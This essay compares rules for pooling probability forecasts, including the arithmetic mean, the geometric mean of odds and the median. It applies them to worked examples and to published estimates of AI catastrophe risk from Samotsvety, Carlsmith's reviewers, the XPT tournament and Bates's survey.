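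An analyst estimating extinction risk faced the same problem. He had fitted several probability distributions to the same data, and the resulting risks differed by many orders of magnitude. He chose the median, and kept it after discussing the choice with the researcher who favours the geometric mean. The researcher saw the case for the median but recommended the arithmetic mean, because the distributions made competing assumptions and the highest estimates showed where the uncertainty lay. The researcher said the priority was to rule out the distribution with the fattest tail, and that the analyst should report both figures.

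### The failing institution

Ord gave another example in which even the geometric mean of odds seems too high. Two experts put the annual chance that an institution fails at 10% and 0.1%, and the value of a decision depends on how long the institution lasts. If the chance is the same every year, the expected lifespan in years is 1 divided by that chance, so the experts expect the institution to last 10 and 1,000 years, respectively.

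| Method | Annual chance of failure | Expected lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the annual chances | 5.05% | 20 years |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.04% | 96 years |
| Average of the two lifespans | 0.198% (implied) | 505 years |

Ord prefers the last row. The annual chance it implies is the harmonic mean of the experts' numbers, which is 2 divided by the sum of 1/0.1 and 1/0.001. A reader pointed out the general pattern. If one expert is right and nobody knows which, an analyst should calculate the decision's value under each expert's number and average the results. The single probability that gives the same answer is the arithmetic mean when the value is proportional to the probability, as with Ord's prize, and the harmonic mean when it is proportional to 1 divided by the probability, as here. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities only when the value depends on the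 logarithm of the probability, which is rare.

Ord concluded that people shouldn't pool first and calculate afterwards. The researcher who favours the geometric mean disagreed, arguing that a rational person has one probability for each event and uses it for every purpose.

They can both be right, because failure in each year is a separate event, and each year of survival makes the pessimistic expert less believable. Starting from equal trust in the two experts, the chance of failure is 5.05% in the first year. It falls to 2.7% a year after ten years of survival and to about 0.15% after fifty. A person with these beliefs has a single probability for each year and still expects a lifespan of 505 years. The 20-year figure follows only if one pooled number applies to every year. The researcher later accepted this explanation from another reader.

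The average lifespan is also a poor summary by itself. On the same assumptions, the institution has a 45% chance of failing within twenty years.

With the annual risks of 1% and 10% discussed earlier, both means gave somewhat different ten-year risks depending on whether pooling came before or after compounding. The difference is far larger for the institution over a century, where the experts' risks are 99.997% and 9.5%.

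| Rule | Pool the annual risks, then compound | Pool the century risks |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 99.4% | 54.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 65% | 98.4% |

Pooling the century risks instead of the annual ones gives a lower result with the arithmetic mean but a higher one with the geometric mean. The geometric mean rises because the pessimist is nearly certain that the institution will fail within a century, and probabilities near 0 or 1 have a strong effect on it.

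The inconsistency arises because compounding is not linear. Over T years, an annual risk p becomes 1 − (1 − p)^T, which is nearly T × p while the total is small but flattens out as it approaches 100%. If all the probabilities stay small, compounding over a decade multiplies each forecast by about ten, which also multiplies either mean by about ten. Pooling before or after compounding therefore makes little difference under either rule, as with annual risks of 0.1% and 0.01%. The order matters much only when at least one forecaster's total risk becomes large.

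The researcher also pooled the experts' full forecasts, which give a probability of failure in each future year. Taking the geometric mean of those probabilities and rescaling gives another constant annual chance, but it is 5.2%, close to the arithmetic mean of the two annual chances and five times the 1.04% from the yes/no question. The researcher considered this type of result a strong argument against the geometric mean. Here again, the geometric mean's answer depends on which outcomes the forecasters considered.

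### How many questions would it take?

Resolved questions could settle the argument for any particular crowd. Suppose that on a set of independent questions the forecasts look like Linch's, so that the arithmetic mean gives 3.4% each time and the geometric mean gives 0.1%. Each event that happens is 34 times as likely under the arithmetic mean's forecast (3.4/0.1). Each event that doesn't happen is slightly more likely under the geometric mean's, by a factor of 99.9/96.6, or 1.034. Multiplying these factors over all the questions gives the strength of the evidence, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If events really happen at rate r, the average evidence for the arithmetic mean per question is

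r × ln(34) − (1 − r) × ln(1.034)

This is also the average difference between the two rules' log scores. If the true rate is 3.4%, the difference is 0.087 in favour of the arithmetic mean. Evidence of 20 to 1 has a natural logarithm of 3.0, so reaching it takes about 3.0/0.087 ≈ 35 questions. If the true rate is 0.1%, the difference is −0.030, which favours the geometric mean, and reaching 20 to 1 takes about 100 questions. The two rules tie at a true rate of about 0.9%.

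These are averages, and 35 questions would often disappoint. With a true rate of 3.4%, the possible results are:

| Events among 35 questions | Chance of this result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 3 to 1 for the geometric mean |
| One | 37% | 11 to 1 for the arithmetic mean |
| Two or more | 33% | at least 380 to 1 for the arithmetic mean |

Only a third of such tests would give evidence of 20 to 1 or more. A test with 100 questions would be much more reliable. If the true rate were 3.4%, two or more events would happen 86% of the time, giving evidence of at least 43 to 1 for the arithmetic mean. If it were 0.1%, there would be no events 90% of the time, giving 29 to 1 for the geometric mean.

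A hundred questions are enough only when the forecasts are this far apart. If the rules gave 2% and 1%, an average of roughly 770 questions would be needed when 2% was right and 960 when 1% was. If both forecasts were a hundred times smaller than in Linch's example, the numbers would be about 3,500 and 10,000. The questions must also be independent, because thirty-five questions about the same pandemic could all turn out the same way for the same reason.

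The Brier score would be a poor measure for this test. On questions where one rule gives 3.4% and the other 0.1%, the rule with the correct probability scores better by only about 0.001 on average, whichever rule that is.

### How good are forecasts below 5%?

The scored data contain many low forecasts, but few are judgments of rare events years ahead, which such a test needs. The Good Judgment tournament used questions that resolved quickly, and its sponsor avoided events that seemed very unlikely or nearly certain. Friedman and colleagues report that people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. Most of the very low forecasts therefore probably concern events that had become unlikely as a deadline approached.

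*Probability aggregation in time-series* describes forecasts to two decimal places, so a volunteer who thought the probability was 0.3% had to enter 0% or 1%. The Metaculus test in 2021 had a similar floor of 1%. Neither dataset can show whether people who say 0.1% know more than people who say 1%.

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, measured calibration on 494,552 Good Judgment forecasts by checking how often the outcome each person thought most likely happened. Overall, people's confidence was close to their accuracy (65.4% against 63.3%), but they did worse at the extremes. Outcomes they gave 95% happened 90% of the time, and outcomes they called certain happened only 84% of the time. On a yes/no question, this means that an outcome a volunteer considered impossible happened about one time in six.

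That is evidence against the idea that an extreme forecast shows special knowledge, at least among volunteers. Replacing a stated 0% with 0.1% before taking the geometric mean treats the forecast as far stronger evidence than it was. Extreme forecasts were least accurate early in a question's life, and forecasts of long-term risks are nearly always early. But Moore and colleagues combined forecasts near 0% with forecasts near 100%, so we can't tell from their figures whether people were more accurate at one end than at the other. Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) found that its users were well calibrated for low probabilities and overconfident for high ones. If that was also true of the Good Judgment volunteers, their low forecasts were better calibrated than the combined figures suggest.

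Friedman and colleagues tested whether small differences between low forecasts carry information. They replaced every forecast between 0% and 14% with the middle of that range, about 7%, did the same at the other end of the scale, and rescored everything. Superforecasters' Brier scores worsened by 86% on average and by 32% on the median question. These percentages are large partly because the original scores were close to zero, but they show that superforecasters' distinctions within the range carried information. For all forecasters together, the Brier score worsened by only 3% on average and improved slightly on the median question, while the log score improved by 1% on average and 7.5% on the median question. For ordinary volunteers, then, a flat 7% was about as accurate as their own choice between 1% and 10%.

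This qualifies Jeffrey Friedman's remark, in a US Holocaust Memorial Museum article about forecasting mass atrocities, that forecasters generally gained most from precision when describing very small probabilities. In these data that was true of superforecasters, and the case for letting a very low forecast pull down the pooled probability is strongest for people like them. For an open crowd with no track record, recalibrating the low forecasts or using the median seems safer than the plain geometric mean.

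There is hardly any evidence for probabilities below 1%. Someone who has learned to be calibrated in steps of one percentage point may be unable to tell 0.004% from 0.008%. A calculation can sometimes distinguish them, as with a lottery, but then the forecast is only as good as the model behind it. The form of the question also matters. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasts of catastrophic risks, asked the public for odds instead of percentages, the answers changed by more than its staff had expected. One staff member thought superforecasters would be less affected.

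Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the institute, leaves open whether people can compare tiny probabilities. People tend to ignore very unlikely events but overestimate their probability when asked to think about them. Some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a government should treat the second number as if it were the first. The institute planned to check whether good forecasters contradict themselves about such events, and to test them in simulated worlds where the true probability is known. It was also trying out comparisons with familiar risks, such as being struck by lightning.

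A reader of the plan suspected that people usually state very small probabilities too high, because someone who believes 0.000001% is more likely to write 0.001% than the reverse. If so, a rule that gives lower pooled forecasts would be closer to the truth. The Good Judgment volunteers made the opposite mistake when they called things certain, but their scale stopped at 1%, and the reader was thinking of numbers a thousand times smaller.

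## How much does the choice change estimates of AI catastrophe?

The choice of pooling rule changes the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by less than a factor of two for some groups of forecasters and by a factor of seven for others, which can turn one chance in six into one in forty. The gap depends mostly on whether a few people give very low probabilities. When a forecast has several steps, the gap also depends on whether the analyst pools each step or each person's final answer.

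In this invented example, five people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. In the second column, the most optimistic person's estimate is 0.0001% instead of 0.1%.

| Rule | Lowest forecast is 0.1% | Lowest forecast is 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |

When one of the five members becomes a thousand times more optimistic, the geometric mean falls to a quarter of its value, while the arithmetic mean barely changes. Two-thirds of the arithmetic mean comes from the person at 50%. The median would stay at 5% even if that person moved to 99%.

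### Eleven forecasters with a track record

Samotsvety (2022) reported how eleven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety answered the question "What's your probability of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe?" The group recruited most of its members for their records on forecasting sites, mainly GJ Open. APS-AI means AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and understand their strategic situation. Forecasters were asked to set aside any catastrophe that happens before such systems exist.

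The member who ran the survey dropped the highest and lowest of the eleven forecasts and took the geometric mean of odds of the other nine, which came to 25%. The forecasts ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so those must be the two that were dropped. Including them raises the geometric mean to about 27%. Samotsvety didn't publish the individual answers, but the arithmetic mean of all eleven must lie between about 29% and 42%. It is lowest if the other nine people all said 25%, and highest if five of them said 3% and four said about 87%.

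Because no forecast was below 3%, the two means can differ by a factor of 1.6 at most, even though the highest forecast is 30 times the lowest.

A second question was how likely an existential catastrophe from AI would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. AGI here meant, roughly, AI that transforms the world as much as a cheap, full substitute for human labour would. The trimmed pool was 38%, with a range from 4% to 98%. With the extremes put back, the geometric mean is about 42% and the arithmetic mean must be between 36% and 49%, so the arithmetic mean could be higher or lower than the geometric mean.

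The choice of members may have affected the estimates more than the pooling rule did. The organiser separately pooled the forecasts of the five members who, before joining, had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously. Their pooled estimates were 14% and 23%, compared with 25% and 38% for the whole group. If the organiser trimmed this pool too, each estimate rests on three forecasts, so one person could have changed it a good deal.

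A reader compared the 25% with a Metaculus estimate of 2% to 2.5%, about a tenth as high. Changing the type of mean could not close a gap that large between two crowds. The organiser gave Metaculus little weight on AI, guessing that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done as much work as reading one long report. He or she also gave little weight to surveys of AI experts, reasoning that most of them don't consider it their job to forecast what very powerful AI will do. These are decisions about whom to include, which an analyst has to make before choosing a formula.

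### Carlsmith's reviewers

Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote the long report. He split the path to catastrophe into six steps, estimated the probability of each step given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities. *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of the report, gives his estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2070 as roughly 5%, raised to more than 10% a year later.

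Open Philanthropy then asked other people to review the report, using instructions reproduced in Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021). Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) lists twelve reviewers who let him publish their comments, with a table of their probabilities.

Three of these answers differ widely. Nate Soares gave more than 77%. He objected to arguments with many stages, so instead of six steps he used three, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. Christian Tarsney multiplied all six steps and got 3.5%. A comment on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* quotes David Thorstad's overall probability as 0.00002%, or one in five million.

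| Rule | All three | Without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 27% | 40% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.3% | 26% |
| Median | 3.5% | 40% |

These three answers were chosen for their spread, so they don't represent all twelve, and each would count for less in a larger group. But they show how far one real expert's estimate in the millionths can separate the two means, which differ by a factor of about 90 with Thorstad and 1.6 without him. The median is no more stable in so small a group, because removing Thorstad moves it from 3.5% to 40%.

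Thorstad's number is the product of several judgements. Such a product can be tiny even if no single judgement seems absurd. For example, six steps at 10% each give one in a million. Someone who would hesitate to give that figure for the whole question may reach it by multiplying.

Good Judgment, the forecasting company, later recruited 21 superforecasters to review the report. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform. Carlsmith describes their pooled answers as medians. The "product" row below is the product of the six figures above it.

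| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters alone | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some of them seek power in very damaging ways | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
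| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Pooled overall answer | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

Multiplying the six medians does not generally give the median overall answer. The product is three times the median overall answer in the column for people working alone, and a fifth of it in the column for the group after discussion. Using only medians, a reader could quote either 0.2% or 1% for the same superforecasters in the same month.

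Changing the question also changed the estimate. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, more than twice their 1% estimate, though over a much longer period.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and specialists forecast the same catastrophes and tried to persuade each other. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause the death of more than 10% of humans within a five-year period. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters put this at 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100. They put human extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%.

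The superforecasters' published figures are medians, and the experts' probably are too. The last two columns below pool the two groups' figures with equal weight, which the institute did not do.

| Catastrophe by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.18% | 0.06% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 7.1% | 5.2% |

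The two rules' estimates differ by a factor of three for 2030 but only 1.4 for 2100, because the two groups disagreed much more, in relative terms, about the next few years. Pooling only the two medians leaves out the disagreement within each group, so pooling the individual forecasts would probably produce larger gaps between the rules.

The conditions in a question can change the estimate more than either choice. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 when asked to assume that AGI, or a similarly transformative AI, arrives by 2070.

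How the question is asked can matter even more. In the institute's survey of the public, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one wording and one in 15 million with another. The two versions gave different examples, and one asked for percentages while the other asked for odds, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible. Taking the median limits the effect of a few strange answers, but it doesn't help when the wording changes nearly everyone's answer.

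### How one survey produced 1.6% and 18.7%

In 2022, *'Dissolving' AI Risk* used the geometric mean of odds to reach one of the lowest headline estimates to come from a group of people worried about AI. Alex Bates, a health economist, posted the essay under the name Froolow and entered it in a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund. The fund put the risk of catastrophe, given AGI, at 15% and offered prizes for arguments that changed its view. According to Bates, lowering that estimate below 3% would have been a major change.

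Bates surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, 14 of whom called themselves at least marginal experts. The respondents gave a probability for each step of Carlsmith's model, which Bates had changed to cover any date and to exclude catastrophes that people cause on purpose with AI they control.

He then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, he drew the answer to each step separately from a random respondent and multiplied the answers together. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used this method in 2018 to argue that the apparent absence of aliens is unsurprising. The geometric mean of odds for these forecasts was 1.6%.

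Readers discussing *Dissolving AI Risk* asked Bates for other summaries of the same answers. Those summaries and the ones in the essay make an unusually complete comparison.

| What the analyst does with the 42 sets of answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Pool each step with the geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Pool each step with the arithmetic mean, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
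| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Mix answers from different people, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Mix answers from different people, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The geometric mean of odds produced both the highest and the lowest figures. When Bates applied it to each step, it raised the pooled probabilities, probably because most people gave most steps more than 50%. An average increase of 11% per step nearly doubles the product of the six probabilities. When he applied it to the final products, many of which were small, it lowered the result. A description of a multi-step forecast that used the geometric mean of odds is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the stage.

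Mixing answers made less difference than the rule did. It lowered the arithmetic mean from 17.3% to 9.65% and the geometric mean from 2.3% to 1.6%. Changing the rule lowered the result by a factor of 7.5 without mixing and 6 with it. (A few missing answers affect these figures slightly.)

Mixing different people's estimates for the steps lowers the result because people who think one step is likely tend to think the others are likely too. In one reader's example, Aida gives each of six steps a 10% chance and Bjorn gives each 99%, so the chance of all six is one in a million for Aida and 94% for Bjorn.

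- The arithmetic mean of their totals is 47%.
- The geometric mean of odds of their totals is 0.4%.
- Mixing their answers at random gives an arithmetic mean of 2.6% and a geometric mean of 0.1%.

If either Aida or Bjorn is right about both steps, the answer is 47%. Mixing makes sense only if Aida could easily be right about the first step and Bjorn about the second, with no connection between the two. The reader doubted this because Aida and Bjorn probably disagree due to a deeper difference in how they see AI.

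Mixing different respondents' answers also gives low answers extra influence. If each person's answers stay together, someone with three very low answers lowers one total in 42. In the mixed forecasts, each of those answers appears separately, so they lower about three in 42. Ten of the respondents gave at least one probability below 10%. Removing the most extreme tenth of the answers to each question, as a reader requested, raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%.

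Bates accepted that almost all his respondents, asked directly, put the risk above 1.6%, so an ordinary average of those answers could hardly have been that low. Another reader pointed to Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, in which the lowest of 44 answers was 1.9%. On both of the survey's questions, the median, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds all fell between 20% and 40%, so the choice of rule hardly mattered for that group, as for Samotsvety.

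Several readers thought the six-step structure was a bigger problem than the averaging. One ran a simulation that gave every step a random probability between 10% and 90%. The expected product is 0.5 to the sixth power, or 1.6%, so random answers would also produce a low risk estimate. If the model instead assumed that humanity survives only if six things go right, the same answers would give a 98% risk.

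### Can one person's doubt be averaged geometrically?

Ross, a reader who worked at the foundation behind the contest, made the most direct objection to the 1.6% estimate. Bates presented his results as the chances of living in worlds with different levels of risk, with roughly a 50% chance that the risk is below 3% and about a 5% chance that it is 50% or more. Ross argued that anyone who believes this must take the arithmetic mean of the risks. That mean, 9.65%, was too close to the fund's own view to win a prize for changing that view.

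His first example used a coin that decides whether a second coin has a 99% or a 1% chance of heads. The overall chance of heads is 50%, and he thought the geometric mean gave 9.9%. But 9.9% is the geometric mean of the probabilities, and the geometric mean of odds is also 50%. He then changed the example to a chance of winning that is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall chance of winning is then 25%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. A bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 20%, so a person who used the 9% would turn down a good bet.

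Another of his examples, which he used for a different purpose, shows the problem more clearly. A person has a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball from a series of urns. Many different mixtures of risks could produce that 10%.

| Description of the same 10% risk | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| Equal chances of a 9.9% risk and a 10.1% risk | 10.0% |
| Equal chances of a 1% risk and a 19% risk | 4.6% |
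| One chance in ten of a 99.1% risk, nine in ten of a 0.1% risk | 0.3% |

All three describe the same draw, and the arithmetic mean is 10% each time. The geometric mean of odds depends on how finely the person has divided their own uncertainty, and a probability for one person to act on can't depend on that.

Another reader noticed that the 1.6% contradicts Bates's own distribution. If there is a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%, those cases alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the average risk.

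Bates answered with an analogy about house fires. An estate agent says that homes in a neighbourhood have a 10% chance of fire each year. A builder then explains that homes wired by one bad electrician have a 50% chance and all the others have a 1% chance. A homeowner should find out who did the wiring, because no home has a 10% risk, and the sensible precautions for a 50% risk and a 1% risk are completely different.

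This is a good argument for investigating, but it doesn't support the geometric mean. If the average is 10%, about 18% of the homes have the bad wiring, and the geometric mean of odds across all the homes is 2.3%. An insurer with 1,000 such homes would expect 100 fires a year, but premiums based on 2.3% would cover only 23.

Bates largely conceded the point about the summary. He said he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and wasn't sure there was a principled reason for it. He had wanted readers to look at the whole distribution, and he considered any single number misleading. He thought a funder should prepare one plan for a low-risk world and another for a high-risk one, and spend more on finding out which world we are in.

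A better defence is that the survey records many people's forecasts, and the geometric mean has mostly scored better for pooling such forecasts on resolved questions. Ted Sanders, who also entered a later round of the contest, made this argument after first objecting to the method. He had written that splitting a probability into sub-probabilities and averaging them geometrically was a sleight of hand that lowers the number without adding information. After rereading the essay, he accepted that Bates hadn't split the probability arbitrarily, because the sub-probabilities came from the people surveyed.

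That defence fits the 2.3% figure, which pools 42 people's own totals, but it fits the 1.6% figure poorly because most of the 5,000 mixed forecasts behind it combine answers from several people and so represent nobody's opinion.

Sanders also explained why the method works for aliens. A person can expect billions of civilisations on average and still think it quite likely that there are none, because the average number and the chance of zero are separate quantities. But the risk of catastrophe is already a probability, so averaging it over possible worlds gives the chance of catastrophe itself.

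In a later estimate, one analyst treated superhuman AI as comparable to humans and humanity as comparable to wildlife, then averaged several rates of decline and extinction. The rates ranged from about 8 in 100 billion to 50%. Their weighted arithmetic mean was 5.99%, more than 400 times the weighted geometric mean of 0.0141%. If the weights express how much the analyst trusts rival ways of measuring the same thing, only the arithmetic mean follows from them.

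In 2023 the essay won a third prize in a successor contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists Bates among the winners. Schukraft (2023) cautions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays.

The announcement restarted the dispute. Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that the headline should have been the arithmetic mean, which he gave as 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla, who recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, thought the main fault was treating the steps as independent. He would have multiplied each person's own answers together and then taken the geometric mean of odds. Bates had already calculated that figure for a reader, and it is the 2.3% in the table. Sevilla's change raises the estimate by less than one percentage point, while Stein-Perlman's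 raises it by eight.

### What to do with an answer of 0%

Sanders also objected that a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean 0%. Bates had avoided this by changing every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%, reasoning that people who gave such answers must have meant "almost certain". He noted that an answer of 99.9% then counts as more certain than an answer of 100%. Likewise, an answer of 0.1% lowers the pooled estimate more than an answer of 0%.

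Sevilla suggested two other methods. One is to ignore anyone who says 0%, on the grounds that they aren't taking the question seriously. The other is to winsorize, which means moving the most extreme forecasts in to chosen percentiles, such as the 5th and 95th. He also noted that the arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, since one high forecast can keep it from falling.

These treatments give quite different results. The table applies them to the invented panel from the start of the section, with its lowest forecast changed to 0%.

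| Treatment of the 0% | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with 1% | 15.4% | 6.3% | 5% |
| Replace it with 0.1% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 5% |
| Replace it with 0.01% | 15.2% | 2.6% | 5% |
| Replace it with 0.0001% | 15.2% | 1.0% | 5% |
| Winsorize at the 5th and 95th percentiles | 14.0% | 4.4% | 5% |
| Leave the person out | 19.0% | 9.7% | 12.5% |

The geometric mean ranges from 1.0% to 9.7%, although the five people's answers are the same in every row. An analyst who wants a low figure or a high one can get it without touching the formula. (In a panel of five, even the 5th percentile depends on how the software interpolates.)

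Leaving out the person who answered 0% has the largest effect and is the hardest choice to justify. It raises all three summaries and more than doubles the median. Someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at 0% has probably rounded down a number they consider too small to bother with, so deleting the answer treats an optimist as having no opinion.

Other answers are harder to interpret. One of Good Judgment's superforecasters gave an overall probability of "20% or around 0%", presumably because the answer depended on how to read the question. The geometric mean would differ depending on whether the analyst treated this answer as 20%, treated it as some tiny number or left it out, while the median of a group of 21 would barely change. This is a practical reason to prefer the median when the answers come from a form that nobody checked and the analyst can't ask forecasters what they meant.

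When using the geometric mean, it is safest to choose the replacement value before seeing the answers and to publish results for at least two values. If the results differ as much as they do in the table, the pooled figure depends more on the replacement value than on the crowd's answers.

### Medians, means and separate camps

Most organisations that publish group forecasts of AI risk report the median. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for the superforecasters in its tournament, as did Good Judgment for Carlsmith's report, and Metaculus does it in its Community Prediction. Samotsvety instead uses a trimmed geometric mean of odds. Bates reported both means with the full distribution because he thought any single figure would mislead. He preferred the geometric mean of odds for summarising the survey answers, since an arithmetic mean treats 99% and 99.99% as nearly the same opinion.

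Not all the organisations that use medians explain why. They probably do so because a median doesn't require a decision about how to handle zeros, and because a few people who answer one in five million, or 98%, can't move it far. But a median doesn't show how worried the most pessimistic people are. The invented panel has a median of 5% whether its two most pessimistic members say 20% and 50% or 6% and 7%, while its arithmetic mean is 15.2% in the first case and 3.8% in the second.

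When a group has split into camps, a single pooled estimate may match nobody's view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in which 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts disagreed about the danger from AI over the next century. The institute distinguished the "concerned" participants from the others and looked for the source of their disagreement. Because the two camps were far apart, any pooled figure would depend mainly on how many people the organisers invited from each.
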